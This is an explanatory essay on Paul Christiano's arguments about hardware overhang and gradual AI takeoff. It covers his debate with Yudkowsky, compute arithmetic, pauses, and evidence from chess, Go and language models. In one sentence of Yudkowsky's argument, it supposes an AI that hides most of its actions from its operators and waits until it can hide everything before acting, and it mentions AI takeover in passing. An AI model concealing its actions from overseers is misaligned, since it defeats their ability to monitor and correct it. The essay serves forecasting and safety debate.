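# Paul Christiano on hardware overhang and gradual AI takeoff

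## Hardware overhang and Christiano's idea of a slow takeoff

In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), a hardware overhang is existing computing power that a new AI system or method could exploit at once. If researchers find the method for building very powerful AI only after chips have become cheap and plentiful, the developers of the first working system could make it much larger, or run a great many copies of it, almost immediately. Everyone else would have little time to react. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks such a sudden jump is less likely than fast but continuous progress, because people will already be using the chips for AI systems that are only slightly worse.

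Compute means computing power, or the total number of calculations used to train or run an AI system. Training produces a model, and running it means using the finished model. Training takes so much more compute than running one copy that the same machines can afterwards run many copies at once. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to vastly exceeding human abilities.

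### Idle chips and busy chips

The idea dates back to at least October 2010, when Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Anders Sandberg gave a talk at a conference on computing and philosophy. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a forecast that several well-known AI researchers had made versions of. They predicted that cheap processing power would exceed that of the human brain within several decades and that software with human-level abilities would probably follow within two decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

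The forecast holds only if hardware is what limits AI. If software is the limit instead, computers keep getting cheaper until someone writes the right program. The later that happens, the cheaper and more plentiful the machines that can run it. Sandberg (2010) therefore concluded in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post from the day after the talk, that if AI does set off runaway progress, that progress is likely to be slower and more predictable if it starts early than if it starts late.

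It is not clear who coined the phrase "hardware overhang", but many readers came across it in *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He used it for the case where, when human-level software is first created, there is already enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by the research group AI Impacts, defines it similarly, as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software arrives, and owners can divert that hardware to AI. In the opposite case, the software arrives before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful AI is expensive and stays rare for a while.

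Some writers use "overhang" in a different sense. A participant in the online discussion *Taboo “compute overhang”* described it as the gap between the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and a more efficient AGI that takes the same compute to train and that AI-aided research could quickly discover. This gap can exist even if no chips are idle. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* discusses the same possibility without using the word "overhang". In that scenario, AI systems become dramatically more capable by finding better software for existing hardware.

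A hypothetical example shows how much the two meanings differ. A company owns 100,000 chips, and a new AI program needs 100 of them per copy. If the chips were idle, or doing work that the company would gladly drop, 1,000 copies can start on the first day. Suppose instead that the chips were already running 1,000 copies of the program when somebody found a method that does the same job with 10 chips per copy. The company can then run 10,000 copies without buying anything.

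"Hardware overhang" can refer to a worry about idle chips or to a worry about chips already in use that a better method could make more productive. Heavy spending on AI removes the idle chips, since somebody will find a use for them. If anything, it increases the number of chips that a better method could make more productive. The argument that people will already be using the hardware is therefore a good answer to the first worry but only a partial answer to the second.

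### What "slow" means

From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He also founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, says he has joined its board and the board's Safety and Security Committee. In September 2026, he explained his decision in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. On 17 November, Constantin (2026) listed him as a member of both the board and the committee in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

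In *Takeoff speeds*, a February 2018 blog essay that is his best-known work on the pace of AI, Christiano (2018) expected a "slow takeoff". He defined this as a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles, before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

World output now grows a little under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes about 19% annual growth, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition if the world spends four years at about 19% before growth reaches 100%, and not if growth goes almost directly from 3% to 100%. The four-year interval must be "complete", meaning that it ends before the one-year interval begins. If the two could overlap, every growing economy would meet the definition, because any year in which output doubles lies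 inside a four-year stretch in which output at least doubles.

Christiano's slow takeoff would still be fast by most standards. He expected AI that was "merely very powerful" to bring growth of perhaps 50% a year before still stronger AI brought 100%, and he thought the gap between them would likely be years, not months or decades. At 50% a year, an economy grows fivefold in four years. He warned that the whole process might last only a few years and that people could easily mishandle it unless they prepared. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* that Tom Davidson, who has modelled such a path in detail, considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer. Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Alexander compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, which has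 a continuous slope but is still too dangerous to try.

A slow takeoff also means that AI has a large effect on the world earlier, at least relative to the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Christiano identified this as the main disagreement in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, the short forum post that accompanied the essay. He thought that weaker systems would radically transform the world before the strongest ones arrived. People who expect a fast takeoff think that something makes the weaker systems far less useful, so powerful AI arrives in a world that still looks fairly ordinary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and the best-known defender of fast takeoff, thought "earlier" was misleading because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to be further off, so they expect AI's large effects at a later date than people who expect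 a fast takeoff do.

Christiano never treated slow takeoff as certain. Alexander (2022) reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano told him a fast takeoff still had about a one-in-three chance. In a forum comment, Christiano gave about a 30% chance to a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it, and perhaps 10 to 20% to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagines, so a good part of what he counted as "fast" was milder than Yudkowsky's scenario. As of 2026, Christiano is more alarmed. He wrote in his statement on joining the board that automated AI research might soon bring a rapid intelligence explosion, though he called the evidence very uncertain.

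### The argument of "Takeoff speeds"

The case for a slow takeoff is short enough to set out in steps.

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI is already enormously valuable. It would bring growth almost as fast, and military power almost as great, as the better one.
3. People see this coming and invest heavily. They buy the machines, hire the researchers and put each system to work as soon as it pays.
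4. When the incredibly capable AI does arrive, it arrives in a world that its predecessors have already changed, and it improves on the best of them by a small step.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step, and investors' behavior has largely matched the third. The argument depends mostly on the second. If a system nearly as good as the final one turns out to be nearly useless, investors have little reason to fund it, and the last improvement brings a large jump in usefulness.

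Yudkowsky attacked this point. In September 2021 he wrote a running commentary on *Takeoff speeds* in a chat channel and then argued with Christiano there. Other researchers joined the discussion, and transcripts came out that November.

Yudkowsky argued that having 95% of the technology need not give even 10% of the effect. Ability may not be proportional to ideas, since a system built on 19 of the 20 crucial insights need not be 95% as intelligent as a system built on all 20. Effect may not be proportional to ability either. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes very little if trials and approval take up nearly all the time. An AI that could hide 95% of what it did from its operators would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting.

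He gave examples as well. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers had no earlier prototypes that flew but were 80% slower. He also pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains are much like ours but who have far less than a tenth of our effect on the planet.

Christiano had answered the chimpanzee argument in 2018, and his reply applies more widely. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could produce a huge gain in abilities that it had not been improving. AI developers do optimise for usefulness. If an easy change would make their product ten times better, they will look for it and make it early. Alexander illustrates the point with a company that designs brilliant products for years but has no sales department. On the day it opens one, sales leap from almost nothing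 to millions, but only because the managers had ignored profit until then.

This seems right about gains within easy reach of people looking for them, but it is less convincing about thresholds. The Wright brothers were optimising for flight, and the aircraft just before the first one that flew still did not fly. Christiano replied that such cases are uncommon in the history of technology, and that past applications of AI, the closest comparison available, have depended relatively little on single key insights. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was leaving out counterexamples. By Alexander's account, Yudkowsky drew comparisons with nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and the Go program AlphaGo, while Christiano drew them with chess programs, ships, computers and the Industrial Revolution. Examples picked this way cannot settle much. It would help more to know how quickly usefulness rises as methods and compute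 improve, which people can measure, at least in narrow fields.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano answers several arguments for fast takeoff, including ones based on evolution, a missing insight, delays in deployment, AI that improves itself and sudden gains during training. None of them is called hardware overhang, so his response to it there has to be inferred from his general argument.

The inference is fairly direct for idle chips. If a slightly worse AI already earns a great deal of money, chip owners have every reason to run it, which leaves little spare hardware for its successor to use. The argument needs a further assumption for busy chips, because a new method could still make all of them ten times as productive overnight. Gradual progress in methods would prevent this, since a version that saves half the compute would be found and adopted before one that saves nine tenths. Christiano's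 opening step implies such progress, but only if better methods do come in partial versions.

One reader raised almost exactly this difficulty in the online discussion of the essay in 2018. The reader suggested that researchers might be solving some crucial part of the problem with the wrong kind of algorithm, one whose computing requirements grow far too quickly as the problem gets bigger. Finding the right kind would then cause a sudden jump, and an especially fast takeoff if the hardware was already sufficient. The reader proposed looking for past algorithms that had made typical problems about 100 times faster to solve in a single step. Christiano asked for examples and said he knew of none with significant economic impact. He wrote that if such jumps were common, it would probably change his view a lot, and even one would change it a bit. The reader could offer only an unpublished result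 from their own research, and doubted that it would ever be commercially viable.

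## Where idle computing power could come from: new models and pauses

The computing power available to run AI could increase suddenly even if methods improve gradually. When a training run ends, the developer can use the machines that trained the model to run it. And if governments or companies hold AI back for a few years while factories keep making chips, those chips will be available when the restraint ends. Christiano has a fairly strong answer to the worry about new models, but he largely shares the worry about pauses.

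### Copies on the day training ends

An idealised example shows the size of the effect. A language model handles text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text, and running the model takes about two per parameter for each token it writes. Suppose a model has 10¹² parameters and trains on 2 × 10¹³ tokens for 100 days.

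1. Training takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.
2. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the computers perform about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
3. Writing one token takes 2 × 10¹² operations, so the same computers can write about 6.9 million tokens a second.
4. If each copy writes 10 tokens a second, which is faster than people talk, the computers can run about 700,000 copies.

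The copies can also run 168 hours a week, so 700,000 of them work as many hours as nearly three million full-time employees.

The number of parameters cancels out of this calculation because training takes three times as many operations per token as running, whatever the model's size. In another 100 days, the computers could therefore generate three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. A developer who trains on more text, or finishes training sooner by using more machines, can run more copies.

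Real systems would run fewer than the idealised 700,000 copies. A chip that writes text one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and a model that reasons at length may use thousands of tokens on a single answer. But even a tenth of that figure is 70,000 copies. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* uses the same comparison between training and running a model to argue that cognitive work will be abundant once AI can do all of the cognitive work of an AI company's researchers.

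### Half the money, six months earlier

Christiano replies in the "Train vs. test" section of "Takeoff speeds", which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss. He argues that if someone can raise $X to train an AGI capable of taking over the world, then it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise $X/2 six months earlier to train an AGI that could "merely radically transform the world", since the investors would have had six months of enormous profits.

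In the example, halving the training compute means dividing both the parameters and the training tokens by about 1.4 (the square root of two). The smaller model takes less compute to run, so the same computers can run about 980,000 copies of it. When the full-sized model is ready, the owner replaces these with 700,000 copies of the slightly better model, so the number of copies falls rather than jumping up from zero.

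However, the machines cannot run the old model while they are training the new one. If the company has a second cluster of the same size for its customers, that cluster runs 980,000 copies of the old model during training. Afterwards, both clusters together can run 1.4 million copies of the new one. This increase is modest and lasts only until the next training run begins. The possible gain depends on the share of its computers that a company already uses to run models. If that share is half, running capacity can at most double, but if it is a hundredth, capacity can grow a hundredfold.

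AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes a more general version of Christiano's point. If adding hardware usually brings outsized gains, developers should already be using extremely large amounts of it by the time AI reaches any given level, because it would be surprising if they had left such a cheap improvement until the end. A jump would therefore happen only if using more hardware suddenly became profitable.

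Yudkowsky thinks it could. He answered that the $X/2 argument makes sense only to someone who has already ruled out self-improvement and thresholds like the one the Wright brothers crossed. An AI might improve itself to the level needed to take over the world, in which case investors could not have bought half of its abilities six months earlier. He allowed that an earlier system might well make money, for instance as a superhuman translator, but did not think this would slow down what came next.

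Counting copies cannot settle this, because it leaves out what each copy can do. If the smaller model can't quite do research and the larger one just can, the world goes from no AI researchers to 700,000, even though all the computers were in use the day before. Christiano's argument does show that a sudden takeoff requires more than a gap between the computing power needed to train a model and the computing power needed to run it. It also requires a steep rise in usefulness from one model to the next.

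### Spending since 2021

Christiano's argument assumes heavy investment before powerful AI arrives. In 2021, according to the transcript he and Yudkowsky published, he thought the world was spending about $100 billion a year on hardware research and development and about $10 billion on AI research and development. He expected the total to reach something like trillions, and chip manufacturing to expand hugely. Someone with a clever new system would then find it hard to pull far ahead of an industry that had already spent trillions. He said that a leap from $100 billion of research and development in total to $1 trillion in a single year would move him towards Yudkowsky's view.

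So far, spending has grown very fast without a leap of that size. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together reported roughly $400 billion in capital spending in 2025, about three times what they spent in 2021, and early in 2026 they were planning to spend more than $600 billion that year. These figures are not directly comparable with Christiano's, because they cover buildings and equipment, some of it unrelated to AI, while his covered research and development. But they are a fair guide to how quickly companies are buying computers, and spending has less than doubled each year. This looks much more like the world Christiano described than one in which investors ignore AI until the last moment.

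Christiano's predictions about prices were worse. Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first made for video games, and Nvidia is the leading seller. Christiano believed that Nvidia was charging about ten times what the chips cost to make, and that competitors such as Google, which designs its own AI chips, would reduce that markup. He therefore expected compute to get cheaper and Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He had already lost money on this bet in relative terms, since Nvidia's shares had risen 70% over the previous year while the other chip companies in his portfolio had risen 50%. He said this made him like the bet more for the next year.

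Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from about 62% in the financial year ending January 2021 to about 75% in the year ending January 2025. This means its prices went, on average, from about 2.6 times cost to about 4 times. Between the conversation and the end of 2025, its share price rose roughly eightfold, while that of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips, rose about two and a half times.

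The failed forecast barely weakens the main argument and may even support it, because companies don't pay four times the production cost for chips they plan to leave idle. The high markup means prices could drop suddenly if competition arrives, and the same budget would then buy more compute. But a price cut can't increase the supply of chips when factories are already full, so it would mostly change who owns them.

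Chips that are already busy could also be switched to running a new model. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which only about $2 billion went on running models for users. Most of the rest paid for experiments and other research, and only a minority went on the final training runs of the models it released. If OpenAI had dropped all its research to run copies of a new model, it could have increased its running capacity to about three and a half times its existing level. That increase is limited, but considerably larger than the argument that computers are already full might suggest. OpenAI would also have had to give up the experiments that its next model depended on, which would have been a loss unless the copies could do something more valuable with the chips.

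Yudkowsky had a different doubt, which was that even heavy investment in a field might miss the part that turns out to matter. In a follow-up comment in the exchange, he imagined somebody spending $1 billion on compute for the true path to AGI before anyone else had put even $100 million into it. Most of the chips are already running or developing close relatives of powerful AI if it develops from today's large language models. But if it comes from some neglected method, all of those chips could be used for it, so the investment that was supposed to prevent an overhang will have created one.

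### What builds up during a pause

Christiano's argument also depends on people using each system as soon as it is worth using. In 2021 he conceded to Yudkowsky that a hard takeoff, meaning a very fast one, was "very likely" if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the AI could do, and then one day became willing. By then AI might be good enough to speed up research enormously, without first having sped it up a little.

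In the commentary he published with Christiano, Yudkowsky gave a reason why developers might hold back like this. He argued that developers with any sense would not use a dangerous system merely to transform the world. They would wait until they could stop anyone else from ending it. A cautious company could therefore create the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for that Christiano expects investors to close.

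A pause on training works a little differently because hardware accumulates during it. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and the largest training run always uses the same share of it, then over three years the largest run grows to twice, four times and then eight times its original size. If governments ban larger runs for those three years but chip production continues, the first run after the ban can be eight times as large as the last one before it. AI is no more advanced then than it would have been without the pause, and probably less. But society faces the whole increase at once, without the two intermediate steps it could have learned from.

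People disagree about how large the step would be. In the online discussion *Against argument from overhang risk*, one participant took the recent shortage of AI hardware as very strong evidence that a pause would not lead to a sharp jump. Another replied that a shortage was evidence for such a jump. Nvidia's 4090 graphics card was four times as good as its predecessor at running models, so if three more such generations came out during a three-year pause, a billion dollars would then buy 64 times as much computing power.

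The 64-fold figure is too high. Nvidia releases these cards about every two years, so a three-year pause would include one or two new generations. Even if each improved as much as the 4090 did, the gain would be 4 to 16 times. The reply is right in principle, though. A shortage means there are no idle chips when the pause begins, but there could still be many when it ends. The number depends on whether companies keep buying. They might buy fewer chips if they could not train larger models, but they would still want chips to run existing models, and they could switch those chips to training as soon as the ban was lifted.

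Christiano takes much the same view of pauses. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, which he wrote in 2023, discusses policies in which AI companies state what safeguards they will need as their models become more dangerous, and when they would have to stop. He thought a pause could reduce risk more than these policies if it was global, long-lasting and effectively enforced, and also halted the development and production of some types of computing hardware. He was much less sure about a pause that applied only to large training runs in the West and didn't limit new hardware, because it could push development into countries with laxer rules and lead to faster catch-up growth later, when more hardware would be available.

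He also suggested that governments might limit how fast the effective training compute of the leading models could grow ("effective" compute counts better methods as well as more chips). The aim would be smoother progress with less risk of surprises. The limit would still keep training runs smaller than the available chips allow, so it would also build up a reserve of unused computing power. Developers would draw on that reserve gradually as the limit rose, instead of all at once. But somebody who broke the limit after several years could make a very large jump, and the longer the limit had held, the larger the jump would be.

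### Using up chips and making more of them

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, another post from 2023, Christiano partly supported the idea that if restraint stores up trouble, developers should move quickly and leave nothing in reserve. His main example was language model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, and agents mattered a lot to overall performance, a little extra money could later bring a large improvement. He called this an overhang, though it consists of neglected software rather than idle chips.

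Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day now through better agents would give back half a day later, because researchers would already have made the easy improvements. He was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day of safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful, since researchers could then study dangerous systems directly. On those numbers, the gain equals the loss, because the world loses one day now and gains half a day that is worth double. Christiano said he was ambivalent about this trade, and he strongly discouraged people from accelerating agents to improve safety.

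The same reasoning partly applies to chips. If AI companies bought every available GPU in 2023, Christiano wrote, they could train larger models the next year. The next increase would have to wait for TSMC to make more GPUs, and the one after that for new factories, so each would take longer than the last. He thought the world would be safer if people had somehow trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for $250 million in 2012, on a larger number of worse computers. Further increases in spending would soon have become too expensive. And because AI would already have been using a much larger fraction of the world's computing hardware, less would have been left to run extra copies.

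Christiano made a similar point that year about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method he had helped develop at OpenAI for training models on people's judgments of their answers. Some critics thought safety researchers should not have worked on it because it made AI more useful. He replied that avoiding it would only have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with more abrupt change once they noticed its abilities. He also argued that slowing the growth of training runs now meant faster growth later from a lower starting point. He would much rather see the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, presumably because it is harder to multiply a $10 billion budget by ten.

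Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also used the overhang argument in 2023. He wrote that it would be safer for AGI to come soon and develop slowly, partly because there would be less of a compute overhang. A year later, news outlets reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars for new chip factories. Critics saw a contradiction, since someone who fears a large stock of chips should not want to enlarge it. Defenders answered that the new chips would go straight into use, so developers would learn from each increase as it came. This is a fair answer to the concern about idle chips, but it doesn't address the concern about chips already in use.

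*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* supports part of each side's argument. It treats investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency as separate overhangs, and calculates the fastest takeoff they would allow, given how quickly developers use them up and how far training costs exceed running costs. In this model, if powerful AI is close, pausing improvements in software efficiency can make the fastest possible takeoff much faster, which counts against some kinds of pause. But increasing investment can do the same, partly because it lets developers run more AI researchers when the takeoff begins.

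Christiano's own estimates also count against building chips faster. In a footnote to the post on sharing information, he pointed out that the time given back must average zero across all kinds of progress, since speeding everything up by one day brings the future one day closer. He put the figure above zero for improvements in AI software and "well below 0" for more and better compute. By his estimates, then, gaining a day by improving agents gives back some of that time later, while gaining a day by improving the supply of chips takes away additional time later, when he thinks time will be worth more.

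## Chess and Go programs on old and new computers

Nobody can measure how much more today's chips could do with better software, because that software doesn't exist yet. For old computers, though, researchers can take a chess program from 2016, limit it to the computing power of a 1995 desktop, and compare its play with that of the best program of 1995. People could have had any improvement in 1995, on machines they already owned, if they had known how to write the program.

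Chess suits this test because programmers have worked on it since the 1950s and measure progress on a single scale, the Elo rating. A player rated D points higher than an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the points available in their games, which is 64% for a lead of 100 and 91% for a lead of 400.

In August 2020 a forum contributor called Hippke published a test of this sort in *Measuring hardware overhang*. Hippke gave less and less computing power to Stockfish 8, the 2016 version of a free program long among the strongest in the world. It still played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov on an Intel 486, a desktop chip from 1994. IBM had beaten Kasparov in 1997 with Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 custom-made chess chips. Hippke estimated that the overhang in chess peaked at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000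 in compute. It was smaller on the oldest machines because a very slow computer can't do much with any program.

### Christiano's two matches

Christiano wanted to know how easily people can improve software, because that affects what happens if AI systems start doing the research. In July 2021, after a discussion with Carl Shulman, he offered up to $10,000 for a careful experiment. His post, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, attributes progress in chess to three factors:

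- better software
- bigger computers
- software that is better adapted to bigger computers.

Some improvements to chess software would not have helped on a 1995 computer, which makes software progress hard to measure. A modern program may keep a table of positions too large for an old computer's memory, or use a method that helps only in a very deep search.

Christiano proposed two matches to separate the factors. The first runs the old program on old hardware and measures how little compute the new program needs to beat it. The second runs the new program on new hardware and measures how much compute the old program needs to catch up. If the new program can win with 1% of the old machine's compute, software has become 100 times more efficient at the old task. If the old program needs 10,000 times the new machine's compute, that efficiency gain accounts for a factor of 100, and the remaining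 factor of 100 comes from adaptation to bigger computers.

He also asked experimenters to match the old machine's memory and, if possible, to remove libraries of opening moves and solved endgames. Large computers helped produce those libraries, so including them would credit programmers with work that hardware had done.

### What the experiments found

Hippke first tried an old program, Rebel 6, on new hardware and reported the results in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Rebel 6 came from a family of programs that had won a world computer championship in 1992. It lost all 1,000 games to a current version of Stockfish, so the gap was clearly huge but couldn't be measured from these games.

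Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one. Over the same period, the processors available for under $1,000 became about eight times faster at running the program. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the compute raised its rating by 189 points, half of the 379 points that separated the two versions on an independent rating list. Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50% of the progress and software the rest.

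That probably overstates hardware's contribution. The 379-point gap is between the two versions running on the same machine, so the 189 points from faster hardware should be added to it. Hardware then accounts for about a third of the total.

Christiano made the other comparison in a December 2021 comment on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Using Hippke's graphs, he compared Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship. A team with the later software could have won that championship while spending about 50 times less on compute than the winner did, and a team with later hardware could have spent far more than 1,000 times less. By this measure, software had contributed several times less than hardware, even though investment in software had grown much faster.

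A 50-fold reduction over 20 years means the compute needed for a given level of play halved about every 3.5 years. The 32-fold figure over eight years gives a halving time of 1.6 years, but this does not show that software progress doubled in speed. The 50-fold figure measures how much less compute a new program needs to match an old one, while the 32-fold figure measures how much more an old program needs to match a new one, so it includes adaptation to bigger computers. Hippke measured it only in games of 30 seconds or less. Stockfish 13 also evaluates positions with a small neural network, which was trained beforehand on a large computer. Christiano had chosen Stockfish 8 to avoid this, because he wanted to count only the compute used during play.

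He added that the answer changes completely if one asks how to reach 2015 performance instead of 1995 performance. Software then looks far more important, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance". Each doubling of compute helps a chess program less than the last. According to Hippke, a doubling adds about 300 rating points on a very slow machine and only about 30 after ten doublings. An old program levels off at a lower rating, and from there even enormous amounts of compute add very little.

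### A 50-fold saving

Christiano applied the 1995 figure to takeoff. A chess team that brought 20 years of software progress back in time could have spent 50 times less on compute than the leader. Hardware improved by more than 1,000 times over the same 20 years, or at least ten doublings. Fifty is 5.6 doublings, so the software progress was worth at most about 11 years of hardware progress. No real team gets 20 years of ideas at once. At the average rate, a team two years ahead of everyone else would have needed about a third less compute.

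The 50-fold gain in efficiency is less reassuring for anyone who cares about winning rather than saving money. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 plays at a rating of about 3,000 on roughly half the compute of a 200 MHz Pentium, a mid-1990s desktop chip. Rebel 6 was rated 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. If those ratings are comparable, Stockfish 8 would have taken about 97% of the points against Rebel 6 on similar machines. An efficiency gain of that size could therefore mean near-total dominance in a contest where small differences in skill decide the result.

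Christiano also noted that a comparison with Deep Blue would give a much more extreme ratio. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, while Stockfish examines only several thousand on a cheap computer of the period, a ratio in the tens of thousands. This ratio exaggerates the difference in cost, since Deep Blue's special chips could examine positions very cheaply. But it shows that the overhang is largest when somebody reaches a milestone early by spending heavily on hardware before the software is good.

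### Is chess too steady?

Several readers doubted that people could learn much about AI from chess. One argued that Christiano had selected a problem with slow, consistent progress by looking for one with a long history and a clear measure of performance. In other fields, the reader wrote, a single paper can cut the compute required by 20 orders of magnitude, or make an impossible task easy.

Chess programs have improved steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps in the rating of the best program between 1984 and 2018 and found none as large as ten years of normal progress. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of normal progress, and part of it occurred because the testers switched to faster computers.

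Christiano replied, much as he had in 2018, that he knew of very few such breakthroughs on problems people already cared about. He saw modern machine learning, like chess programming, as a slow accumulation of small tricks, and offered similar prizes for studies of other problems, such as factoring large numbers. He is right that one well-measured field is better evidence than none. But the reader's objection still limits the use of the 50-fold estimate, because that figure gives a typical size for 20 years of steady improvement and doesn't measure how often improvement is unsteady.

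Another reader thought that neural networks made the comparison obsolete, and used Go as an example. KataGo, which uses a trained network, can reach the rank of a strong amateur on a single processor core with almost no search. Older programs could not reach that rank even on large clusters. The reader credited this mostly to hardware, which had made it practical to train the networks. Christiano answered that if doubling research effort brought similar returns in several fields, he would expect something similar for neural networks.

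Hippke's tests suggest that neural networks also make old hardware less useful. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program with a large network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a slow machine. Some older machines could not run such a network at all, and an overhang of old chips is less useful if the new method needs more memory than they have.

### AlphaGo and the neglected game

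Go is the harder case for Christiano. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, years before many experts had expected. Yudkowsky saw this as the kind of jump that would be unlikely if Christiano's view were right. Christiano tried to measure the jump in September 2021, in a published discussion with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress.

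Weaker Go players may start with extra stones on the board, so players often measure differences in strength in stones. Christiano estimated that programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, which is not far from that trend. He attributed one of those stones to AlphaGo's use of more compute during play.

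AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and was about another eight stones stronger. Christiano called it AlphaZero, the name of a later program, but his figures come from the AlphaGo Zero paper. By then DeepMind was seven to ten stones above the trend, and Christiano thought compute explained about three of them. He granted that DeepMind was about five years ahead of its nearest competitors.

He revised this the same day, using Elo ratings. Go programs had gained about 200 points a year, and DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012. That is 16 years of normal progress in about five years, which put DeepMind 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for faster hardware, and some more because programs that play against versions of themselves get inflated ratings. The same inflation appears in chess, where Stockfish's own tests show a gap of 631 points between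 versions 3 and 13, instead of 379. That left seven to nine years. In a later note he settled on ten, and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

Yudkowsky distrusted Christiano's unit, the "stone". He wondered what the history of chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps, and worried that somebody had searched for a scale on which AlphaGo looked predictable. He also doubted that the programs of 2012 had been as strong as Christiano assumed. Christiano answered that a stone was just a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph of earlier progress predated AlphaGo. Yudkowsky accepted the point about the unit. The conversion hardly matters, since the estimate in Elo made the jump look larger.

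Christiano explained the jump in Go by the lack of earlier investment. Very few people had worked on Go programs, and DeepMind put far more engineering into AlphaGo than anyone had before. A newcomer can leap ahead when its effort is large compared with all earlier work, and he expected this to become rarer as a field grows and more money depends on it. Chess fits this explanation, since many programmers competed for decades and no comparable jump occurred. His forecast of gradual takeoff therefore depends on powerful AI coming from a crowded field. He accepted that progress would be extremely fast if AI systems improved AI the way AlphaZero improved at Go.

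### Older and newer language models

Language models are a closer comparison, and the largest single change in their design was the introduction of the transformer in 2017. Until then, most were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a text in order and carry forward a running summary. A transformer can instead directly access every earlier token. Almost all large language models since then have been transformers.

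In the same 2021 discussion, Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever innovation now helped more than spending four times as much on compute. Yudkowsky asked whether transformers would have passed that test. Christiano looked up the original paper and read it as showing a gain of about 100 times for English-to-German translation and 10 times for English-to-French. He counted this as evidence against his view, though he suspected something was wrong with the larger figure. A reader who rechecked the paper's results got anything from no gain to more than 300 times, depending on the method.

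Another reader connected this to overhang. LSTMs seemed to stop benefiting from greater size at around 100 million parameters, so the later transformers arrived, the more unused compute researchers would have had. Christiano agreed that this could cause a hard takeoff if the old method stalled far below the scale at which people were already doing AI research. He gave the example of a method that stalls at 10²⁵ operations when researchers have 10³⁰, and a replacement that is more than ten times better. He didn't think transformers had been such a case.

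*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how the transformer's advantage over the LSTM changes with scale. The researchers trained small models of both types, with up to 29 million parameters. To match the transformers at a low level of accuracy in predicting text, the LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute, and at a higher level they needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves gives a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017 training runs and, for even an early form of transformer, about 352 at the scale of 2023.

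The gap widens because the two curves have different slopes. Suppose an LSTM's error, above the minimum that no model can avoid, falls with compute C as C^(−a), while a transformer's falls as C^(−b), with b larger than a. The factor by which switching to a transformer reduces the compute needed to match an LSTM then grows as C^(1−a/b), where C is the LSTM's compute. If the slopes were equal, the exponent would be zero and the factor would be the same at every scale.

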